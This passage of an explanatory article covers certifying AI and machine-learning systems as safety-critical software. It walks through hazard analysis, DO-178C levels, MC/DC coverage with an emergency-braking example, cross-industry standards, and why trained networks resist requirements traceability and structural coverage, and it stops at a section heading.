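# Certifying AI systems as safety-critical software

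## What it means to certify safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could contribute to death, injury or serious damage. It runs aircraft controls, car brakes, railway signals and infusion pumps. Before the public depends on such a product, an authority or an independent assessor usually examines evidence about it. Certification is the resulting formal finding that a defined product, used as defined, meets stated requirements. The practice developed around programs that engineers write line by line, whereas a trained AI model gets its behaviour from data. Most AI systems have never been through a comparable process. How far they could be certified depends partly on engineering and partly on standards, law and money.

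### Hazards, severity and two kinds of fault

Whether a program is safety-critical depends on the system it is part of. An image classifier is harmless when used to sort holiday photographs but can cause harm when used to detect pedestrians. NASA bases the classification on a hazard analysis. Software is safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, or if it controls a function involved in one. Software that doesn't cause the hazard, such as the code in a fire detector, also qualifies if it mitigates the hazard, limits the damage, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it.

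*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, a commentary on the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, treats a hazard as a state or event in which most of the causes of an accident are already present, with perhaps one or two missing. The computer scientist Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. A system that automatically detects and suppresses fires mitigates that hazard, but engineers then have to ask how the system could fail and what new hazards it introduces.

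Severity is how bad the result of a failure could be. US aviation rules sort failure conditions into five categories, from catastrophic (the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing) down to no effect, and require that worse conditions be rarer. For catastrophic conditions, the official guidance suggests a probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby gives a calculation that leads to this figure. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ hours. Each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Failure here includes doing the wrong thing or something unintended, which is often worse than stopping. Severity also determines the software's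 assurance level, which is the degree of rigour required of its developers.

The ILO Encyclopaedia separates random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear and happen at unpredictable times, from systematic faults, which are errors in specification or design that cause a failure under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the systematic kind as a weakness in every product of a type, and lists missing requirements, poor verification and software among the causes. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are all systematic. The standards handle the two kinds separately. In semiconductors, a manufacturer has to meet numerical targets for random failures, but manages systematic ones through a rigorous development process and leaves them out of the calculation (Rajaram, 2020).

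Engineers usually protect against random failure by adding a spare. Suppose each of two computers has one chance in 10,000 of breaking during a flight, and the two break independently. Both will break on about one flight in 100 million. Now suppose that both run the same program, and that on one flight in 10,000 a combination of inputs makes the program fail. Both computers receive those inputs and both fail, so the spare does not make this kind of failure any less likely.

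A software fault shared by two redundant units destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to one conversion of a floating-point number into an integer. Engineers had found seven variables at risk in such conversions and protected four. They judged the other three safe and left them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%, but they were wrong about one. Its conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor when it detected any such error, on the assumption that its hardware had failed and the other unit would take over. The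 error therefore shut down what the Board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment", first the standby unit and then, almost immediately, the active one.

Redundancy can help against systematic faults, but only where the two channels differ. According to Microchip, another chip maker, IEC 61508 lets a designer claim one assurance level more for two elements together than for either alone if they are sufficiently independent, for example because they do the job in different ways. The designer may do this only once. Two copies of one neural network are not nearly independent enough. A thousand cars running the same network are not independent drivers either, since if one makes an error on a given input, all the others can make the same error.

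### The parts of a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the international vocabulary for this field. It defines certification as third-party attestation about an object, and attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. For AI products, at least one of these elements is usually missing.

Certification applies to a particular version of a product in a stated use. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the approved design of an aircraft includes the software's requirements, its executable code and an index of its exact configuration. The FAA also requires a check, before official flight tests, that the correct version is installed. The stated use matters just as much, because practically the same software in a new use is a new object for certification.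 Ariane 5 is again the standard example. Its inertial unit had worked well on Ariane 4, and the project kept the function that later failed for commonality, although it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Nobody had tested the unit against the new rocket's trajectory, and the Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use had validated it.

Requirements must be written down before anyone can determine that a product meets them. ISO/IEC asks only for a stated need or expectation, which can be detailed or general. However, a requirement as vague as "the model should behave sensibly" would give an assessor little to check.

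Evidence may concern the product, such as tests or a mathematical proof, or the way people built it, such as the developers' competence and the coding rules they followed. An argument must connect this evidence to the claim of safety. In a safety case, the applicant sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the applicant follows a standard instead, the committee that wrote the standard had such an argument in mind but mostly didn't write it down. Rushby thinks that a standard may fit an unusual system badly without anybody noticing, and that a safety case may be a poor one. After a British military Nimrod crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the aircraft's safety case had been worthless.

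Whoever judges the software has to be independent. For ISO/IEC, a third party neither answers to the provider nor has a user's interest in the object being assessed, and a consultant who works under the provider's control counts as the provider. The same vocabulary lists consumer-protection regulators as examples of *second* parties because they represent users, which, taken literally, might keep an aviation authority from counting as a third party. But the *Certification body* entry in the glossary of ERA, the EU rail agency, follows a sister standard that allows a certification body to be governmental, with or without regulatory authority. Ordinary usage covers both kinds. The FAA leaves much of the checking to engineers whom it approves but the applicant employs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies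 such as Airbus, Renault and the French railways, uses "certification" in a broad sense that need not involve an external authority. Its proposals are useful, but a company would not hold a certificate just because it followed them privately.

Duties continue after approval. ISO/IEC provides for surveillance (repeated checks that the statement still holds), suspension and withdrawal. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) says that anyone who reuses approved software should review its service history and plan a remedy for any safety problem found there. Anyone who modifies the software must work out what the change affects and reverify the software accordingly. ISO/IEC also states explicitly that a certificate does not legally guarantee that the product will work.

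### The authority approves the aircraft

People in the industry speak loosely of "certified software", but an aviation authority does not issue a certificate for a program by itself. On the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* page, a "product" is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. The authority can also authorise certain pieces of equipment against a technical standard. In either case software comes in as an aspect of the thing under approval. The European rule is similar. An applicant who wants to use a method other than the recognised software standard, DO-178C, needs approval from the European agency "on a product or ETSO article basis", according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). (An ETSO article is a piece of equipment that meets a European technical standard order.)

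Rushby explains that certification assesses components as part of the whole aircraft because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers had thought separate. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the wing's leading edge to retract during take-off. Engineers examining either system alone could easily have missed this. The drawback is that a supplier cannot establish a component's safety once and sell the result to every customer. Rushby would like more modular methods.

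### What the object would be for a trained model

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Delseny and colleagues write it h_θ, where θ stands for the parameters. A model might take a camera image as input and output the position of a runway. Training sets θ. Usually, an algorithm runs batches of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Inference is running the trained model on new inputs.

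Developers usually define and train a model in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch. The resulting model consists of a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them, and it needs other software, called the runtime, to execute it. "Runtime" also covers the software that executes an agent built on a model. Research code often uses one package as both framework and runtime, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

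A frozen model is one whose parameters no longer change once it is in service. A model that keeps learning in operation soon differs from the version an assessor examined. Delseny and colleagues consider only models that finish learning before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers often shrink a model after training so that it fits on a small computer, by removing connections or by storing each parameter in fewer than the usual 32 bits. Either step can change the outputs. The model is frozen only after this shrinking, and any later change reopens the entire qualification.

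For AI, the counterpart to "used as defined" is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. A runway detector might have an ODD of daylight, paved runways and a certain range of approach angles. Bello and colleagues reserve the term for the AI component and use "operational domain" for the system as a whole. Developers also use the ODD to guide their choice of training data, since data that leave out wet runways provide little support for a claim about wet runways.

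An assessor who is told only that a model is certified would therefore still need to know which parameters were certified, in which runtime, on which hardware, within which operational design domain, and inside which product.

### What resembles certification

Tool qualification is the process most similar to certification. A compiler or test program doesn't run on the aircraft, but an error in one can introduce a fault into the aircraft's software or fail to catch one. The FAA defines tool qualification as a process for obtaining credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". The supplier of a qualified tool therefore has evidence that an authority accepted for one use on one project. The next project has to make the case again, though it may be able to reuse much of the paperwork.

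Some suppliers develop a component before they know what product it will go into. Carmakers call such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes certain conditions, such as a maximum temperature or an external circuit that watches for errors, and an assessor may certify the component on those assumptions. Whoever builds the component into a product must then show that the assumptions are true for that product. The closest equivalent in aviation is reusable software, such as an operating system. A developer may reuse the evidence for it from one aircraft project to another, but the software never gets its own certificate. Certifying a component this way depends on how well the supplier states its assumptions. Ariane's inertial unit came with no statement of the operating limits that its design implied, and the Board thought every mission-critical device should be required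 to have one.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that dates from December 2023, is used to certify organisations. An auditor checks whether a company has policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. BSI, Britain's national standards body, describes its accreditation on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page as one "to certify organizations", and ISO QSL (2026), a company in the certification business, says that ISO/IEC 42001 "isn't a standard for AI tools". BSI offers technical assessment of products as a separate service, according to a BSI (2025) brochure. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is third-party certification, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue it, but it does not certify individual AI systems. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU's AI Act, which concerns individual AI systems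 and their safety as products.

IEEE CertifAIEd, a mark from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to safety certification because it can apply to an AI system, but its requirements differ. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* page lists transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a braking system could do well on all of these and still brake too late.

A benchmark score is a test result. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing only determines a characteristic of an object according to a procedure. Certification also requires someone to specify what score the intended use needs, since 99% might be excellent for captioning photographs but far too low for detecting trains. Someone independent must then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

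An AI company's safety report on its own model can be at most what ISO/IEC calls a declaration, meaning attestation by the first party. Such a report may be candid and technically better than anything an outsider could write. Many fall short of a declaration because they describe tests without naming requirements that the model had to meet. The term "assurance" can also cover a developer's own work. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for work by developers, by firms that deploy AI and by outsiders. The roadmap counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and describes specialist third-party firms as a relatively small part of it.

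### Three cases

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells a model that reads chest X-rays, and no outside body has assessed the model. The certificate applies only to the company. The auditor may well have confirmed that the company has a procedure for assessing the risks of its models, and an assessor of the X-ray product could use this as evidence about the company's process. But nobody independent has determined how often this version of the model misses a tumour, or in which patients.

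In the second case, a carmaker runs an unassessed model on a chip with a functional-safety certificate. The certificate lets the carmaker rely on the chip maker's analysis of hardware failures, as long as the carmaker respects the chip maker's assumptions. It covers the chip's calculations but not the model's errors, so the model could still mistake a white lorry for sky even if the chip works perfectly.

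The third case is a public code repository with a notice that reads "research use, not for safety-critical production". The notice records what the developers intend and what responsibility they decline. It is not a safety assessment, and neither is the absence of a notice on a popular repository. The notice is probably accurate, since the usual development cycle for neural networks, as Bello and colleagues observe, has no formal qualification steps and ends when the performance figures are good enough. If the licence allows, a manufacturer could still copy the code, freeze the version, write requirements for it, produce the missing evidence and submit the result to an assessor as part of its own product. Any approval would apply only to the manufacturer's product, so the notice would still apply to the original repository.

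## How established standards build confidence in software

The evidence such a manufacturer would need depends on the industry. Aviation, cars, medical devices, railways and nuclear plants each have their own software standards. The aviation standard, DO-178C, is among the strictest and contains most of the ideas in the others. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it in December 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. EASA expects an applicant who follows the standard to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

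The previous edition, DO-178B, dates from 1992. According to Pothon (2012) in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the committee that revised it saw no need to make compliance harder and set out to improve the text "without raising the bar". The committee put guidance on newer techniques, such as mathematical proof, in separate supplements. Explanations written for DO-178B therefore mostly still apply.

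### From the failure condition to the code

Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed or misbehaved, and the worst outcome sets the level of the software that performs the function. *DesCert* (2022) lists the levels as A for a catastrophic failure condition, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect. Level B, for instance, covers failures that make it harder for the crew to cope with adverse conditions and may seriously or fatally injure a few people on board.

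The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) counts 71 at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Level E software has none. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work cannot be the person who produced it. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, counts 33 objectives that need independence at Level A, 21 at B and 8 at C.

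Level B has only two fewer objectives than Level A. It omits the most demanding form of test coverage and a check on machine code that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source. The bigger difference is in independence, since a Level A project needs a second person for 12 more of its checks.

An objective is a result that the developer has to demonstrate, and the developer is mostly free to choose the method. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) points out that DO-178 does not prescribe a particular development process. A team can even use Scrum, a method built around short cycles of work that many people would think incompatible with aviation paperwork, as long as the team still produces the chain of documents.

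The chain begins with the aircraft system's requirements for the software. Developers use these to write high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do. They then refine the high-level requirements into an architecture and low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from directly. The source code comes next, followed by the executable program that runs on the aircraft's computer.

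Engineers verify the result of every step against the step before. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists, for a real project, seven objectives for high-level requirements alone. The requirements must comply with the system requirements and be traceable to them. They must also be accurate and consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer and in line with the project's writing standards, and any algorithms in them must be accurate. Engineers often draw this process as a V, with development steps going down the left side and a matching verification activity opposite each step on the right. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes this model as still central to civil aircraft certification.

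Traceability links requirements, code and tests, so an assessor can check which requirement any line of code serves and which tests cover any requirement. Missing links reveal requirements that the developers forgot to implement or test, and code that nobody asked for.

### Tests come from requirements, and coverage checks the tests

Testers write test cases from the requirements. At Levels A to C, they must cover both high-level and low-level requirements, and at Level D only the high-level ones. Some tests use normal inputs, while others check robustness under abnormal conditions. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions engineers try.

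Code that passes all of these tests may still contain behaviour that no requirement mentions. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why a tester cannot foresee this from the requirements alone. Given a requirement to monitor a red stop light, one programmer might read the red lamp directly, while another might write that the light is red whenever it is neither green nor yellow. The tutorial treats the two versions as equivalent, but if the power fails and all three lamps go dark, the second version will still report a red light.

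Structural coverage analysis addresses this gap. A tool usually records which parts of the code ran during the requirement-based tests, and engineers investigate any code that did not run. They write any missing test or requirement and remove code that serves no purpose. If the code belongs to an option that this aircraft doesn't use, they have to show that it cannot run by accident.

DO-178B does not allow testers to raise the coverage figure by reading the untested code and writing a test that makes it run. A tester who works from the code tends to assume that whatever it does is correct, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. Coverage is a measure of how thorough the tests were, not a method of testing, and Hayhurst and colleagues think the phrase "MC/DC testing" does more harm than good.

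How closely the engineers have to look depends on the level:

- At Level C, every statement in the program must run at least once.
- At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false.
- At Level A, the tests must in addition achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

Statement coverage is weak. Hayhurst and colleagues give a few lines of code in which one test runs every statement but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

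### A worked example of MC/DC

A condition is a single true-or-false question, and a decision is the whole expression built from such questions. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision by itself. Carmakers also use this measure. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake might follow a simple rule: brake if the system is switched on (A) and either the radar (B) or the camera (C) reports an obstacle. Four tests are enough to meet the requirement for this decision, "A and (B or C)".

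| Test | A: system on | B: radar reports | C: camera reports | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that changing A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would not be enough, because each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Among three tests, at most two pairs can have different outcomes, which leaves one condition without a pair. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests.

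Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the Level B rule, since the decision is true in one and false in the other. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the camera and written "A and B", a mistake that Test 4 catches.

The four tests do not catch every error. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", a camera report triggers the brakes even when the driver has switched the system off. All four tests still pass, and they even satisfy MC/DC for the wrong code. The error would be caught if test 2 were replaced with one in which the system is off, the radar is silent and the camera reports an obstacle, because the faulty program would brake when it shouldn't. The new set would still have four tests and satisfy MC/DC. A tester who starts from a requirement such as "never brake when switched off" has a fair chance of thinking of this case, but one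 who only wants full coverage has no reason to prefer it to the original test 2.

Running all eight combinations would settle the matter here, but NASA notes in its software handbook that running all 2ⁿ combinations is often impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in five Level A units from two aircraft models, four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 independent inputs, running all of the roughly 69 billion combinations at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC requires a minimum of 37 tests.

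Even so, developers have complained about modified condition/decision coverage for decades. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many respondents called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to how little had been written on the subject.

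### The same idea in other industries

According to IEC (2010), a main purpose of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, is to help committees in particular industries write their own standards. ISO 26262 for cars and the rail standards both grew out of it. Under every scheme in the table, as under DO-178C, how much evidence the developer must provide depends on the harm a failure could do or the importance of the function.

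| Standard and edition | Grades | What sets the grade | What a higher grade brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, aviation (2011) | Levels A to E | Severity of the worst failure condition | More objectives, more independence, stronger coverage |
| IEC 61508, general industry (second edition, 2010) | SIL 1 to 4. Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use: SIL 1, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵; SIL 2, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶; SIL 3, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷; SIL 4, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk | More techniques "highly recommended", more independent assessment |
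| ISO 26262, road vehicles (second edition, 2018) | ASIL A to D, below which ordinary quality management is enough | Severity, exposure and controllability | More techniques "highly recommended", tighter hardware targets |
| IEC 62304, medical software (2006, amended 2015) | Classes A to C | Worst injury possible, after allowing for safeguards outside the software | An architecture from Class B, detailed design of every unit at Class C |
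| EN 50716, railways (2023) | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | The safety analysis of the railway system | More mandatory techniques, stricter separation of roles |
| IEC 60880, nuclear plants (2006) | Category A, the highest of three | The function's importance to plant safety | The strictest development rules, usually alongside a different backup system |

The SIL figures in the table apply to functions that work continuously or often. For a function that rarely has to act, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve, each SIL instead specifies a range for the probability that the function fails when needed. This range is between one in 100 and one in 10 at SIL 1, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

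The grades do not correspond exactly from one industry to another. DO-254 is the aviation standard for electronic hardware, the counterpart of DO-178C. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared it with the automotive standard, ISO 26262, and found that ISO 26262 matched it on process assurance but had weaker requirements for traceability, independence and verification methods. A chip that satisfies the highest automotive grade may therefore still lack evidence that an aircraft project needs. The medical software standard, IEC 62304, is looser still in one respect, since it does not prescribe any level of structural coverage.

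EN 50716 replaced two older rail standards, one for signalling software and one for software on trains. IEC 61508 is also being revised. IEC circulated a draft of the new software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for comment and a vote in February 2025. The vote on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains current until the third is published.

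The new edition tightens several rules for ordinary software. According to IEC (2026), it adds requirements on regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). The general part has more detailed requirements on staff competence and the independence of people who carry out assurance activities. It also mentions artificial intelligence in its scope, but IEC (2026) limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance.

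### Unintended braking, from hazard to evidence

Suppose a car on a motorway brakes hard for no reason. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate this event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). It gets S3 because a high-speed collision from behind can kill, E4 because cars spend a good part of their time on fast roads with traffic behind them, and C3 because few drivers could prevent the crash. The top rating on all three scales gives ASIL D.

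Each step down on one scale generally lowers the grade by one. If the engineers limit the braking so that most drivers behind can react in time, they might argue for C2 and thus ASIL C. The people who assign these ratings rely on judgement, and they often work for the company that will bear the resulting costs.

Engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause. They divide the goal into requirements for the sensors, computer, software and brakes, which inherit the ASIL D grade. They write software requirements, such as the rule in the coverage example, and trace each one to the design, code and tests. They review the design and test each unit with normal, extreme and invalid inputs. MC/DC is "highly recommended" at ASIL D, so in practice a company must either achieve it or justify an alternative.

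Engineers also inject faults, such as corrupting a value in memory or cutting off a sensor, and check that the car doesn't brake in response. They calculate the rate of random hardware failures that could violate the safety goal, with a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Finally, someone outside the team's chain of management assesses whether this evidence shows that the system meets the goal. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) also uses an ASIL D emergency brake as its example, and argues that such engineering work, not the processor, accounts for most of the cost.

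Cars commonly combine ASIL D braking with ASIL B perception. ISO 26262 permits a similar arrangement, in which two sufficiently independent ASIL B channels together meet an ASIL D requirement. However, each channel must be able to prevent the hazard in question if the other fails. If the car brakes whenever either the radar or the camera reports an obstacle, a false report from one sensor is enough to stop it, so having two sensors gives no protection against unintended braking.

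The car can also brake wrongly when nothing in it is broken. For example, the camera system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry, even though the chip calculates correctly, the code follows its requirements, and every test in the coverage example passes. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case because it deals with malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies and from foreseeable misuse. The industry calls this subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

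Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual bridge. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They change the design or restrict its use to address the known hazardous scenarios, and they search for unknown ones, largely by driving and simulation, until the remaining risk seems acceptable.

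In the example, the designers could require radar and camera to agree before the car brakes. This would prevent many false alarms, but the car would also miss more real obstacles, so someone has to decide how many more missed obstacles to accept for fewer false alarms. When a trained model mistakes one object for another, ISO 21448 usually covers the error, because the computer has worked as its designers intended.

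### What the process says about failure

The main criticism of these standards is that process evidence does not measure how often software fails. Rapita Systems lists a failure rate beside each aviation level, 10⁻⁹ per hour for Level A and 10⁻⁷ for Level B. These rates are for failure conditions of the aircraft, so they do not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody can calculate a program's failure rate from the fact that it satisfies 71 objectives.

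IEC 61508 also gives software no failure rate, only a grade of "systematic capability" from SC 1 to SC 4, which reflects how thoroughly the developers guarded against design errors. A product can therefore have a safety integrity level (SIL) with a numerical failure target even though nobody has measured how much its software contributes to the chance of failure. According to IEC, the third edition distinguishes more clearly between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability.

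Hayhurst and colleagues, who support the aviation approach, concede that nobody has been able to define objective test measures of software quality. They add that the usual statistical methods of quality control, which work well for physical devices, do not apply to software. *Software Safety Arguments* cites some evidence that software developed by a process-based approach may not always reach the required level of assurance, and proposes collecting evidence about the product instead. In 2014, some thirty years after the first DO-178, *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* proposed testing whether such standards work at all.

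Pothon recounts that the DO-178C committee planned to write a rationale for each of the standard's objectives early on, partly because this would have settled some of its debates, but the text wasn't ready in time. It ended up in a companion document, DO-248C, and NASA researchers later worked out the standard's unstated argument in a report for the FAA.

Defenders of the standards point to the service record. Airliners have flown with software developed under DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, since the 1990s, and code that failed to meet its requirements has caused very few accidents. The DO-178C committee reasoned similarly when it kept the basic principles of DO-178B, which it thought had proved their value. Under IEC 61508, a developer can make a version of this argument for an individual product by citing the operating history of existing software as evidence that it is "proven in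 use". The IEC has revised the annex on this for the standard's third edition.

The record is a good reason not to dismiss the standards, but critics have several answers. One is that a fleet flies too few hours to demonstrate the target failure rate. The fleet in Rushby's calculation flies about 10⁷ hours in its whole life. Even a perfect record over that time would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the target for a catastrophic failure condition.

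It is also hard to tell how much the software standard contributes to airliners' safety, because the same aircraft have experienced manufacturers, cautious designs, duplicated equipment, trained pilots and a culture of investigating every incident. A third of the standard's objectives might provide nearly all the benefit, but nobody knows which ones, because regulators have never let a comparison group of airliners fly without meeting them.

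The record also excludes, by definition, failures in which the software met its requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The code did broadly what its designers had specified, so a count of programs that broke their requirements would omit both crashes, although they are plainly relevant to whether the software was safe. DO-178C leaves such specification errors mainly to the system safety assessment, so the software process depends on others having identified the hazards correctly.

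Safety cases do not supply the missing number either. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. When they altered the examples published by the methods' inventors, every method could produce implausible results. Rushby argues that this happens because the methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it.

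Nuclear engineers commonly refuse to claim that a single software-based system fails less than about once in 10,000 demands, however well it was developed. If a plant needs higher reliability than that, it must have a second system of a different design. The limit is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it stops anyone from treating a very thorough development process as proof of a very low failure rate.

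Engineers wrote the software behind this service record from explicit requirements and could read it line by line, so the record is most persuasive for similar software. A developer who produces a program in some other way cannot rely on that record alone and has to show that the same checks would still find the errors.

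## Why a trained model does not fit requirements, traceability and coverage

On a trained model, engineers cannot carry out some of those checks, and others succeed without finding anything. The argument for this, which recurs throughout the literature on certifying machine learning, has four steps:

1. The standards build confidence through a chain that leads from requirements to code and tests.
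2. A trained model's behaviour comes from data, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement.
3. Structural coverage reveals little about a neural network, because one input can run nearly all of its code.
4. The usual search for unintended behaviour looks for code that has no requirement or that no test has run, so it fails on a network.

The argument is strong for networks that recognise things in images, but much weaker for networks that approximate something engineers could already calculate. It does not depend on randomness, since a frozen model normally gives the same output for the same input.

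Engineers noticed the problem decades ago. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) cites a 1996 paper by Morgan, Bedford and colleagues that gathered requirements for a standard on neural networks in safety-critical applications, and a 1999 paper by Rodvold that adapted the classical waterfall process for neural networks. Both touched on traceability, but neither solved it. In 2017, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki compared the recommendations of ISO 26262, the car standard, with how people develop machine learning in practice. Some of the standard's methods carry over easily. Engineers can inject faults into a computer that runs a network, or measure its processor load, without knowing what the software does inside. Code inspection and MC/DC carry over less easily because they rely on the logic being in the code.

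In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International reviewed the existing software, hardware and system standards and produced *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" that SAE published as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. According to Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee concluded that existing standards are not adequate for safety-critical AI and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, put the conclusion a little more mildly, saying that traditional methods are not sufficient *on their own*. The milder wording seems right, because much of the old process still applies. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning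 Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, checked each DO-178C objective and found that planning, configuration management and quality assurance work for a network at any level.

### The missing middle of the chain

Engineers can write high-level requirements for a network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, wrote some for a hypothetical system that uses a camera to read runway signs while an aircraft taxis. The network has to process a 128 × 128 pixel image within 100 milliseconds and recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall. It has to do so "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility", but this wording doesn't make clear whether dusk counts as normal lighting.

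Under the accuracy requirement, the network must detect signs with an average precision above 95%, calculated as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. This ratio, which machine-learning engineers usually call recall, ignores false alarms, so a network that found every sign and also reported dozens of nonexistent ones would pass. The wording would be easy to fix, but even a correct percentage would only limit how often the network may be wrong, without specifying which signs it may get wrong.

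In ordinary software, developers would now refine these statements into low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl think this is generally impossible for the functions given to neural networks. If engineers could break "find the pedestrians" into smaller problems with precise requirements, they could program the solutions by hand. Computer vision engineers tried this for decades, and neural networks then outperformed their programs. On this view, the difficulty comes more from the function than from the network.

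Without low-level requirements, there is nothing to trace the code to. In an ordinary project, a trace can be as simple as a comment above a piece of code that gives the number of the requirement it serves. A network's code only multiplies, adds and applies a simple mathematical function, repeatedly, and would look the same if the network were trained for a different task. The behaviour is in the weights, which make up most of the parameters, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that nobody can map these to individual functions.

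DO-178C has a category for parameter files, such as configuration tables, which change what a program does without changing its code. A file of weights resembles these, but classifying it as one leaves the original problem in place, because the developer must still verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

Their own solution works only at Level D. They finish training before the software process begins, hand over the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, and have programmers write the code from it. At Levels A to C, the developer would have to trace those requirements and show that the tests cover them. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the developer can meet every objective that applies. This reading of the standard is legitimate, but it works because the standard requires so little at Level D.

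### One test, full coverage

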